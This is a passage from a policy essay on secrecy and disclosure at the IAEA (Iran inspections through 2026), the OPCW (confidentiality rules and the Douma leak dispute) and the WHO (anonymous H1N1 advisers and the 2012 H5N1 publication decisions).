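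The samples contained two particles of what looked like processed natural uranium. In December the agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some work took place later. It also found that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the Parchin building. The Board then closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work.

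Confidentiality did the agency little good, because the leak had already revealed the arrangement's most controversial feature and Amano could not publish the safeguards that might have made it acceptable. Nobody has explained publicly why describing the sampling procedure would have harmed Iran's security, given that Iran knew the procedure and the agency later confirmed the main point.

### Iran since the attacks of 2025

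On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives this chronology and reports that new American and Israeli attacks, starting on 28 February 2026, again stopped the agency's work.

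Between the two wars, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The agency kept this text secret too. In a published statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025), Grossi described it in general terms and said it was a "safeguards implementing document" and therefore "not a public one". On 20 November 2025 the Board passed a resolution asking him for regular reports on Iran's uranium, including its locations and quantities. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reported that the resolution prompted Iran to cancel the Cairo agreement.

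By mid-November 2026 the agency still had no access to the bombed sites. Since February its inspectors had visited only Bushehr, a power station that runs on Russian uranium. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the first war began, but cannot establish where that material is now. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that Iran does not necessarily have one (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, its first such referral of Iran in 20 years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

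Iran says it has not suspended its obligations. Its ambassador, Najafi, told the Board that Iran was "simply unable to perform them" while attacks and threats continued (*Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). This position is hard to reconcile with a law that suspended cooperation outright. In August, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had demanded an approved protocol for wartime inspections before anyone could visit the damaged sites, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

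Neither side changed its position in November. Najafi told the Board that Iran would consider inspection requests one by one and review which inspectors it admitted, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* from Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections could resume only after the threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against attack.

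### Did the agency leak Iran's secrets?

Iran justifies some of these restrictions by accusing the agency of passing Iranian secrets to Israel. In June 2025 unnamed sources claimed that Israeli intelligence had obtained Iran's confidential letters to the agency, according to Iran Front Page's *Informed Sources*. In November 2026 Eslami accused Grossi personally of giving Iran's enemies sensitive information, as Al-Ahed News' *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries* reported.

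There is little public evidence that Grossi passed on secrets. An Iranian outlet published documents that Iran said its agents had taken from Israel. One was an Israeli request to meet Grossi when he held an earlier post, and another was an email exchange between Israel's ambassador to the agency and someone at the University of Washington. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, which reprinted an Israeli newspaper's account, found no concrete proof in them. The newspaper is not neutral, but documents like these would not show that he had passed on secrets even if they are genuine.

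Iran faces a more serious problem even without leaks, because the United States and Israel belong to the agency and can read its reports to the Board. On 27 February 2026 members received a report that drew attention to Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026). The two countries attacked Iran the next day. The timing does not show that they used the report, since both have their own intelligence services and the agency had observed traffic at Isfahan on commercial satellite images. But a government facing attack understandably fears telling inspectors where its uranium is if its attackers will then receive that information through official channels.

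The United States made this fear worse in November by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran suggested that the money might tempt inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi wrote back that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency can discipline its staff, but it cannot stop a member state from trying to buy information from them.

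### Who gains from leaked Board reports

Journalists regularly see the restricted reports on Iran within hours of their circulation. The Associated Press had the report of 27 February 2026 that same day (PBS News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*), and Reuters had the report of 4 June just as quickly (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Board later released both.

| Date of report | Date of release by the Board | Days between |
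|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2025 | 11 September 2025 | 8 |
| 27 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 5 |
| 4 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 6 |

A leak of an Iran report therefore tends to bring publication forward by about a week, to the week before the Board meets. Delegates arrive after the headlines have appeared, and a government that wants a tough resolution can use the coverage to build support. Dawn noted that Washington could use the February report to argue that Iran was hiding its nuclear activities. Leaks also help research groups such as the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, which posts the reports and uses their figures to estimate how fast Iran could make a bomb.

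Leaks of confidential information usually harm Iran. In December 2020 it told the agency in a confidential letter that it planned to install three more groups of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant. Reuters published the details after the agency reported them to its members. Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality* says Iran's envoy complained that the report had reached the media before Board members could find it. Leaks also harm the agency, which is blamed even though any of its roughly 180 member governments might have been the source. Governments without press contacts learn from the news what other delegations already knew.

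But leaks can also suit the Iranian side. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, printed the text of the November 2026 report as an exclusive in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). It added that the report did not in itself prove that Iran had diverted material to weapons, an important qualification that a short news story could easily omit.

Iran can also reply officially by asking the agency to circulate its comments as a public document. It took only three days to submit a rebuttal of the report of 31 May 2025, according to the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). This right of reply is one of the fairer parts of the system, although a long legal note rarely gets as much attention as the accusation.

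The Board's official releases also raise a legal problem. Under paragraph 5, the agency needs a country's consent to publish summaries of its nuclear material, and the Iran reports list uranium stocks by level of enrichment. Iran has objected to this detail for years. Its Permanent Mission in Vienna argued in *Communication Dated 10 July 2013 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2013) that all information from inspections should count as confidential. That goes too far, because paragraph 5 plainly lets the agency give the Board specific information. But Iran has the better reading of the text on publication. The Board's best answer is that it could hardly refer a country to the Security Council without publicly explaining why.

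Leaks are a poor substitute for a publication policy because they cover countries very unevenly. Several governments want Iran in the news, so the public learns a great deal about it from leaks. Leaks are much less likely to expose weak inspections in a country that no well-connected delegation wants to embarrass.

### Nuclear safety: reviews among governments

The agency also supports work on preventing accidents, where openness has increased more. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, each country with nuclear power plants writes a report on their safety, normally every three years. The other members send written questions and then discuss the report at a meeting in Vienna. The convention has no inspectors or penalties and relies on criticism from other governments.

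Article 27 keeps the content of these debates confidential and protects information that a country marks as secret. Article 25 requires members to publish a summary of the issues and conclusions, but they must agree on it by consensus, so any government can refuse to accept a sentence that embarrasses it. The usual argument for this secrecy is that governments speak more frankly in private.

The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 weakened that case. Japan had gone through several of these reviews while the Fukushima Daiichi plant was inadequately protected against a large tsunami. Outsiders cannot tell from the public summaries whether other governments had raised the danger. Critics also faulted the agency during the accident for doing little more than relaying information from Japan.

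In September 2011 the agency's members adopted an action plan under which it would publish the results of its safety review missions if the host country consented. They also asked it to give the public its own analysis of what might happen in a future emergency. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety later agreed that the agency would post their national reports after each review meeting unless the government concerned objected. Previously, a report was published only if its government chose to publish it. Article 27 of the convention still keeps the debates at review meetings confidential.

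Changing the default was a modest but useful reform. A government can still keep its report secret, but it has to ask, and anyone can see that the report is missing from the website. The same approach would be riskier for safeguards, because a safeguards file may show an enemy where the uranium is, whereas a safety report mainly describes what a country has done to protect people, including its neighbours.

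### How much more the agency could publish

Trevor Findlay, an arms control scholar who reviewed the whole organisation in *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (2012), is among the critics who want the agency to be more open about its work. In 2012 Russia and other member states also complained that they did not understand how the agency was deciding where to concentrate its inspections. The secretariat responded with two long papers on its methods, in 2013 and 2014.

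The agency has good reasons to withhold some of what it knows. Details of a centrifuge could help another country build one, and the location of enriched uranium could help someone steal or bomb it. An unexpected result may also have an innocent explanation, as the Fordow particles may have had. If inspectors published every anomaly before the country had a chance to explain it, governments would have more reason to restrict what inspectors see. Grossi and Amano also had no authority to publish on their own a document they had agreed with a state in confidence.

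These reasons apply less well to the restricted annual report. The number of inspections that missed their goals measures the agency's performance and need not identify a plant or reveal a design. The agency did not obtain this number from a state in confidence, so paragraph 5 does not obviously cover it. Some governments would dislike having their delays and refusals published, but embarrassment is not a security harm. The Board already releases far more sensitive material about Iran within days, so it could release these parts of the annual report without a new treaty.

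## The chemical weapons inspectorate: confidentiality rules and the Douma dispute

Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Many other chemicals also have both civilian and military uses, so the OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has to inspect private factories as well as military stores. When governments negotiated the treaty, chemical companies feared that inspectors would leave with their recipes and customer lists. Feakes (1998) reports in *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* that industry speakers at a workshop that year recalled that they had made protection for business information a condition of supporting the treaty.

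Governments also had worries, because the treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, including a military base. During the negotiations, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reviewed how earlier arms control agreements had protected secrets. The negotiators used the nuclear agency's safeguards rules as their model.

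Feakes notes that the resulting rules were meant mainly to protect business secrets and were "never intended to perpetuate secrecy in the field of chemical weapons". But they soon had that effect. By 1998 more countries had admitted to the OPCW that they possessed chemical weapons, and the organisation could not publicly name them. Workshop participants heard that this damaged its credibility. They also heard that the OPCW had been overcautious in its first year to win the trust of governments and companies, and that industry already considered confidentiality a much smaller problem.

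### What the rules protect

The main rules are in the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. Information is confidential if the country that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General, who heads the OPCW, thinks disclosure could damage that country or the mechanisms for carrying out the treaty. Member states routinely receive general reports on inspections and each other's declarations. The public gets general information that members have agreed to release, and anything a country agrees to publish about itself.

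OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but the ban on revealing confidential information has no end date. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. The Director-General must discipline staff who break the rules and may lift their legal immunity in serious cases. The confidentiality annex exempts the OPCW from liability for its employees' breaches, even when a company's trade secrets leak.

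The organisation's confidentiality policy, OPCW (2017), divides secrets into three levels.

| Level | Likely effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harms the treaty's effectiveness or credibility, or the interests of a state, company or person | General reports on inspections, routine letters, some internal decision-making |
| Protected | May do substantial damage to the same interests | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished production methods |
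| Highly Protected | Would do serious damage to them | Samples and laboratory results, site photographs, customer lists |

Evidence that inspectors had made a mistake would damage the treaty's credibility. By protecting that credibility, the policy leaves room to treat embarrassment as a harm, which the Tshwane Principles do not allow. Classification lasts indefinitely unless someone sets an end date or removes it. Even unclassified papers stay inside the organisation and its member governments until someone with authority clears them for release. An outsider may ask the Director-General for information but cannot appeal a refusal.

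The Director-General must open an investigation if a member state alleges a breach or if there are reasonable signs of one. Investigators write a full confidential report and a shorter version that any member state can request. The Director-General then decides the penalty. For a former employee, this can be a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again or the loss of financial entitlements, and he doesn't have to consult the staff disciplinary committee first. Having one official open the case, supervise it and decide the penalty is a poor arrangement when the person under investigation has criticised the organisation's own work.

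Disputes between a member state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality can go to the Confidentiality Commission. Its 20 members, four from each of five world regions, come from a list of government nominees. Feakes reports that the commission put its registry at the Permanent Court of Arbitration to separate itself from the OPCW's staff, although some commissioners had close ties to their own governments. Employees and members of the public cannot bring cases to the commission.

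### Inspecting a plant with a secret process

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Suppose a government suspects that a pesticide factory in another country is making an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory's real secret is a catalyst that makes its pesticide cheap to produce. An inspection under the treaty and the OPCW's policy could go like this:

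1. Before the inspectors arrive, the company works out which secrets would really hurt it if they got out. Government escorts then tell the team that the catalyst store and one control panel are sensitive and have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
2. The team leader explains what the inspectors need to establish, namely whether the factory's reactor makes a chemical that the treaty controls. The two sides agree on a route through the plant.
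3. Workers cover the panel's temperature and pressure readings and log off the computers. The inspectors can still examine the pipes, ventilation and waste tanks, where work with nerve gas ingredients might leave signs.
4. The company does not want to open all twelve of its storerooms, so the inspectors pick three at random. The company cannot safely hide anything because it doesn't know which three they will choose.
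5. The inspectors take a sample from the reactor and set their instrument to report only whether controlled chemicals are present. The result shows nothing about the catalyst.
6. The process diagrams stay locked up at the plant. The inspectors clean their equipment and change their clothes before leaving, because dust on a sleeve could carry traces of the catalyst.

If the company refuses access to something important, its government must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way, perhaps with purchase records. The government cannot remove a finding from the team's preliminary report if the inspectors still consider it relevant after discussing it. Managed access eases the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, because inspectors can detect cheating without learning much else.

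The public sees almost none of this, because the inspection report is normally classified as Protected. Few outsiders mind this secrecy when a routine factory visit finds nothing wrong, but they care much more when the OPCW investigates whether an army has gassed civilians.

### The attack and the leaked documents

On 7 April 2018 around 40 people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Videos showed two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed, and bodies with foam at the mouth. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites, before any inspector had reached the scene. Syria and Russia accused the rebels of staging the attack.

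The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, a team that investigates alleged chemical attacks in Syria. The mission could not say who was responsible. *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* (Arias, 2025) says the Syrian government itself had requested this limit. Arias became Director-General in July 2018, during the investigation. In its interim report that month, the mission said it had found chlorinated chemicals but no trace of nerve agents. Its final report, on 1 March 2019, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The report also said that the two cylinders could have been the source.

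In May a group of academics called the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He concluded that the cylinders had been "manually placed rather than being delivered by aircraft", as quoted in *OPCW Forced To Pay Damages To Whistleblower*, a blog post by the307 that argues the attack was faked. Only the government side had aircraft, so his conclusion suggested that the rebels had placed them.

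WikiLeaks then published an email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December. In the email, a member of the team accused the OPCW of altering the investigators' findings to make the evidence of a chemical attack look stronger, according to a news report in the CIMPLE database. The report also quotes minutes of a meeting with toxicologists, who saw "no correlation between symptoms and chlorine exposure" and thought the heavy frothing at the mouth had appeared too soon.

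Critics concluded that managers had suppressed dissent. In January 2020 Henderson told a meeting of Security Council members that the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened, according to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020). He added that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard.

The toxicologists' advice is the critics' best evidence. In *‘Highly Protected’*, the journalist Aaron Maté identifies them as German military experts and quotes a later legal filing in which the OPCW acknowledged that the final report did not include their information. This is good evidence that the mission left out something important, but it does not show why. The mission may have preferred other advice, and it conceded in its final report that the symptoms could not identify a specific chemical. Even so, it should have told readers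 that experts had doubted that chlorine caused the symptoms.

### The inquiry into the leaks

In 2019, Arias ordered an inquiry into breaches of confidentiality. The Deputy Director-General, Odette Melono, led it with the help of two outside investigators (Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). They interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) called Henderson "Inspector A" and his colleague Brendan Whelan "Inspector B".

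The investigation found that Henderson had given university professors a USB drive of Highly Protected files after his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He had told the professors that they were officially working for the OPCW. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Whelan had left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing confidential details with people who still worked there. Both men refused to cooperate with the investigation. The investigators called the breaches deliberate and serious, but did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the assessment to the website.

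The inquiry also challenged the two men's authority. Henderson was not a member of the mission. He served at its command post in Damascus and gave it what the report called minor support, including on visits to some sites. Whelan never left the command post because he lacked the training for fieldwork. He had agreed to the interim report in writing. The mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, and he was gone for about six of them. Arias said of the two men that "when their views could not gain traction, they took matters into their own hands".

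The OPCW published Syria's eleven questions about the inquiry, along with its reply, in *Note Verbal* (Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, 2020). Syria pointed out that the OPCW's own notices had listed Henderson on the team visiting Douma. It also asked for the reports of three outside engineering experts the mission had consulted, with the experts' names removed. The OPCW replied that Henderson was not a member of the mission and that it had authorised and protected its exchanges with the experts, but it did not say whether it would release their reports. It added that the inquiry's purpose was not "to assess the content of the information".

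That was a legitimate limit for a disciplinary inquiry, but it left the main question unanswered, because a breach of confidentiality does not make an engineering calculation wrong. Henderson's role was also larger than "minor" suggests, since the inquiry itself confirmed that he took measurements at one site and helped process the cylinders.

Arias censured Whelan, who appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In 2026 it awarded him 20,000 euros because the OPCW had not followed due process. He had asked for 350,000. *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026) points out that the case concerned disciplinary procedure, not what happened at Douma. In *OPCW admits it suppressed key dissenter in Douma chemical cover-up*, Whelan claims that the case also confirmed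 his wider accusations of deceit. The award suggests that the OPCW treated him unfairly, but it does not support those wider accusations.

Maté reports that one charge against Whelan concerned two letters to Arias, the Director-General, that contained the toxicologists' Highly Protected information. The OPCW could reasonably object if a former employee sent secrets by an insecure route. But staff need a safe way to tell the Director-General that a report is wrong, and preferably an independent office they can also tell, as Kaye recommended. If writing to the Director-General can count as a breach, people who doubt a report have little reason to follow the rules.

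### The finding of January 2023

In June 2018, member states gave the OPCW the power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. A joint UN investigation with the same task had ended in November 2017 because the Security Council could not agree to renew it. The OPCW then set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which investigated Douma for two years and published its report on 27 January 2023.

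The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter took off from Dumayr airbase and dropped the two cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. The team drew on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, and satellite images. Outside experts helped simulate how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread. The team also considered whether someone had staged the scene, and found no concrete evidence that anyone had.

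This is much stronger evidence than either the leaked documents or the 2020 inquiry, because the team tested the disputed question directly. It also had Henderson's assessment, which Arias had passed on. Some caution is still warranted, because the team belonged to the organisation whose reputation was at stake, the Syrian government refused to cooperate with it, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. But the critics have not produced an explanation that fits all the evidence as well as the team's does.

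### Whether secrecy made the dispute worse

The OPCW had a good case that the leaks misrepresented unfinished work. *Leaked OPCW documents*, a review of the WikiLeaks material, notes that four of the first six documents concerned the interim report. Those four could not show what the mission knew eight months later. The review also says that supporters of an anonymous whistleblower spent weeks on social media treating his claims as fact before anyone could read his documents.

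This defence is weaker against Henderson. He had not seen the witness interviews or the laboratory results, but those matter less to whether a falling cylinder could have made a particular hole in a roof. The three experts' calculations matter a great deal, but outsiders could not compare them properly with his because the OPCW did not release the full reports.

The controversy began before any inspector disagreed, when Syria and Russia claimed that the attack was staged. They would probably have rejected the final report even if the OPCW had been more open. But secrecy gave neutral readers a reason to take their claim seriously. These readers learned from a leak that a veteran inspector disagreed with the official account, and then watched the OPCW investigate him without publishing a detailed answer to his argument. A short section on the disagreement in the March 2019 report would have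 made the leaked assessment much less surprising.

The mission had to protect its witnesses above all. Government forces retook Douma within days of the attack, so many witnesses or their relatives were living under the government the witnesses were accusing. A statement could identify a witness without naming them if it placed them on a particular staircase at a particular time. Laboratory names and details of how couriers moved samples also deserved protection.

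None of this applied to the engineering. The OPCW could have removed the experts' names and published their reports, including the measurements and assumptions behind the simulations. Syria had asked for redacted copies, so it would probably have consented. The mission could also have summarised the toxicologists' doubts and explained why it reached a different conclusion. In a small team, colleagues might guess who held a dissenting view, and the Federal Reserve studies suggest that some people would then keep quiet. An unsigned summary would reduce that risk, and it would have harmed Henderson and Whelan less than the public dispute did.

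There is no public sign that the OPCW has changed its rules on publishing investigations since 2023, but Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Six months later, Arias wrote that the new Syrian authorities were cooperating well. In July 2026 the OPCW restored the voting rights that Syria had lost in 2021, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). Under the annex, the OPCW may release any information about a country with that country's express consent. The new government has little reason to protect Assad's secrets, so Arias could ask it to consent to releasing the Douma engineering files.

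## The World Health Organization: unnamed advisers in 2009 and the bird flu research meeting of 2012

On 11 June 2009 the WHO declared an influenza pandemic after consulting a committee whose members it refused to name. The virus, a new strain of H1N1 known as swine flu, had appeared in Mexico and the United States that spring. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that nearly every country has joined, the WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency but must first hear from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, also consulted this committee about when to raise the pandemic alert to Phase 6, which meant a pandemic had begun.

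### Why the WHO kept the names secret

The committee had 15 members and an adviser, but the public knew only the name of its chair, John Mackenzie. Chan said anonymity protected the members' integrity and independence, according to *World Health Organization Scientists Linked to Swine Flu Vaccine Makers*. Mackenzie had worked with the WHO during the SARS epidemic of 2003 and remembered the pressure that drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and worried governments put on its advisers. In 2009 some vaccine makers had a strong motive to lobby the committee, because they had contracts with governments that would take effect once the WHO declared Phase 6.

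The WHO normally released its advisers' names only after they had finished their work. That causes little trouble when a consultation lasts a day, but the committee the WHO convened in 2009 served for more than 15 months.

Mackenzie's experience gives the policy little support. He said that he was the only member anyone could have approached and that nobody had, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010). This does not show that nobody would have approached the other members if they had been named. But the contracts that gave companies a motive to lobby also gave the public good reason to ask whether any of the advisers had worked for those companies.

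### The accusations of 2010

The pandemic turned out to be milder than many experts had feared, and critics asked who had gained from the declaration. In June 2010 the British medical journal BMJ published *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation into the advisers' links with industry. An accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, reported that the expert who wrote the WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs was taking payments at the time from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu. Most of the experts had disclosed their industry ties elsewhere. The WHO would not say how much it had known about these ties or what it had done about them.

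The same month, the Council of Europe's assembly, made up of members of parliament from across the continent, accused the WHO, European health agencies and governments of a "waste of large sums of public money". In a press release, it also claimed overwhelming evidence that the WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2010). The WHO repeatedly denied that drug companies had improperly influenced it, according to CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*.

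The WHO released the names and declared interests when it announced the end of the pandemic on 10 August 2010, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO declares flu pandemic over; experts behind response to be revealed* (2010). Five members and the adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, none of which the WHO considered serious enough to exclude anyone. One member, Neil Ferguson, said in Scrip's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* that the committee had never advised on antivirals or vaccines, so he did not think commercial interests were relevant. His answer is only partial, because advice to declare Phase 6 could bring vaccine makers a great deal of money even if the committee never mentioned vaccines.

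### What the Fineberg review found

By then a separate committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, was already reviewing the WHO's response. Journalists could attend the sessions where it heard testimony, and its witnesses included the BMJ's editor and Paul Flynn, the British politician who had written the Council of Europe assembly's report. The committee also had full access to the WHO's internal documents. Mackenzie was originally a member, which would have meant reviewing his own work, but he resigned and gave evidence instead.

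In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the committee reported that it had found no malfeasance and no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions or tried to. The committee relied heavily on interviews and on the WHO's own files, which might not record an informal conversation with a company. But the timing of the declaration also counts against the accusation, because the WHO waited to declare Phase 6 until the virus was clearly spreading within communities in several regions. Mackenzie testified that in May several countries had made "quite an impassioned plea" for the WHO to hold back, and some committee members thought it had waited too long.

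The review also rejected the charge that the WHO had exaggerated the threat, because critics were judging it by what everyone learned later. In an early study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of them died. In August 2009, American government advisers described a scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 people would die in the United States. The actual number was far lower, but governments had to order vaccine before anyone could know that.

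Fineberg's committee was much more critical of the WHO's secrecy. It concluded that the WHO should have named the advisers from the start, because their anonymity had increased suspicion that the organisation had something to hide. It also found that the WHO had been too slow to deal with possible conflicts of interest. In late April, before raising the alert from Phase 4 to Phase 5, Chan had consulted only the chair, vice-chair and rapporteur of the Emergency Committee.

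Some of the damage came from a correction that staff made to a WHO web page in May 2009 without telling readers. The page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on how widely a disease had spread. Critics accused the WHO of quietly changing the definition to suit swine flu. Accusations that it was rushing to Phase 6 to help the drug industry began to appear in July, but the WHO did not publish a response until December.

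The advisers disagreed about anonymity. Eight members and the adviser answered the review's questions, and five of the nine wanted the WHO to publish the names. They argued that openness would increase confidence in the committee's advice, though some added that the WHO would then have to help members deal with lawyers and the press. The other four, including Mackenzie, wanted to keep the names secret.

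The review recommended that the WHO publish each proposed member's name, background and relevant relationships at the time of appointment. A public comment period would normally take too long, because an Emergency Committee may have to meet within two days. The review therefore suggested that members start work on probation while the public commented. It also called for clear rules for disqualifying people and an ethics officer to manage conflicts of interest. It agreed that the committee's discussions should stay private so that members could speak frankly, but argued that this privacy made openness about their selection more important.

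Lobbying is a real danger, but the WHO can reduce it by requiring advisers to report any approach and by removing those who have a stake in the decision. Outsiders cannot check for conflicts of interest if they do not know who the advisers are. To justify keeping the names secret, the WHO would have to show that its advisers faced threats or pressure it could not control in other ways, which it did not do in 2009.

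Since then, the WHO has named the members of its emergency committees while they were still working, including those on the MERS virus in 2013 and Covid-19 in 2020, and it issues a statement after each meeting. Under the amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025, the Director-General must give the committee's composition as well as its views when announcing an emergency. Members of international advisory bodies, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, now commonly have to disclose their interests too.

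The discussions are still confidential, but the WHO has sometimes revealed how divided a committee was. In July 2022 its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox an emergency and told reporters that nine of his advisers had opposed the declaration and six had supported it. The public learned that he had overruled the majority, but not how any individual had voted.

### Two papers on bird flu

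Withholding a dangerous laboratory method is easier to justify than withholding an adviser's name, because it may protect the public rather than the organisation. In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan had each altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study influenza because their infection resembles the human disease in some ways.

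The US government, which had funded the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should publish the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the main findings without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The board could only advise, but the journals postponed publication and the researchers paused this kind of experiment for 60 days. The board members' statements and the later official ones appear in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

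The WHO then invited 22 people to a closed meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. Under tight security, they read both the full papers and the versions with details removed. They agreed that the journals should eventually publish the full papers, for three main reasons:

1. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the same mutations in wild viruses, and the results might help with vaccines.
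2. The methods were already in wide use, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed.
3. Nobody had a system for sending the missing details only to people with a legitimate need, and creating one would take too long.

The group wanted the journals to wait for a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the research to the public. In news coverage of this result, UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) emphasised the delay, while *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012) emphasised the decision to publish. The second report quoted Fouchier, whose own paper was under discussion, as its source for the consensus.

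In late March the American board met again to consider revised versions of both papers. It heard a classified security briefing and saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

| Date | Group | Kawaoka's paper | Fouchier's paper |
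|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | US advisory board | Withhold details (unanimous) | Withhold details (unanimous) |
| February 2012 | WHO meeting | Publish in full after a delay (consensus) | Publish in full after a delay (consensus) |
| March 2012 | US advisory board | Publish in full (unanimous) | Publish after clarifications (12 to 6) |

The majority concluded that Fouchier's revised paper would not help anyone misuse the research in the near future, because the altered virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also worried that other countries would cooperate less on influenza if the United States appeared to be hiding useful health information. The six dissenters thought the virus did seem to have both properties. They doubted that monitoring laboratories could make much use of the mutations soon, and warned that wild viruses might evolve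 differently.

The US government accepted the majority's advice in April. The Dutch government gave Fouchier an export licence for his paper, and both papers appeared by the end of June. There is no public evidence that anyone has used them to cause harm, but this does not show that the dissenters were wrong about the risk.

### Who was in the room

The Geneva meeting included both lead researchers and Anthony Fauci of the National Institutes of Health, which had funded them, according to CIDRAP News' *FLU NEWS SCAN* (2012). The editor of *Nature*, which was considering Kawaoka's paper, also attended, as did health officials from countries where bird flu was circulating. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that a member of the American advisory board took part. Most of the participants knew a great deal about influenza, but several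 had a professional interest in seeing the research published.

The researchers had to attend because only they could explain their experiments, and the American board later acknowledged that their clarifications in Geneva had led to the revised papers. But the WHO could have let them give evidence and then asked them to leave while others decided. The consensus would have been more convincing if it had come from a committee with no stake in the papers and more security specialists.

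A closed meeting was the only practical way for experts to examine the papers before deciding whether to release them. It could settle technical questions, such as whether an informed reader could reconstruct the missing methods, but not how much risk of a pandemic the public should accept in return for better monitoring of bird flu. The WHO seems to have recognised this limit, because it told participants they were there to find practical solutions for the two papers and promised a further discussion of the social questions. It held a broader meeting in February 2013, months after publication and shortly after scientists ended their pause on the research.

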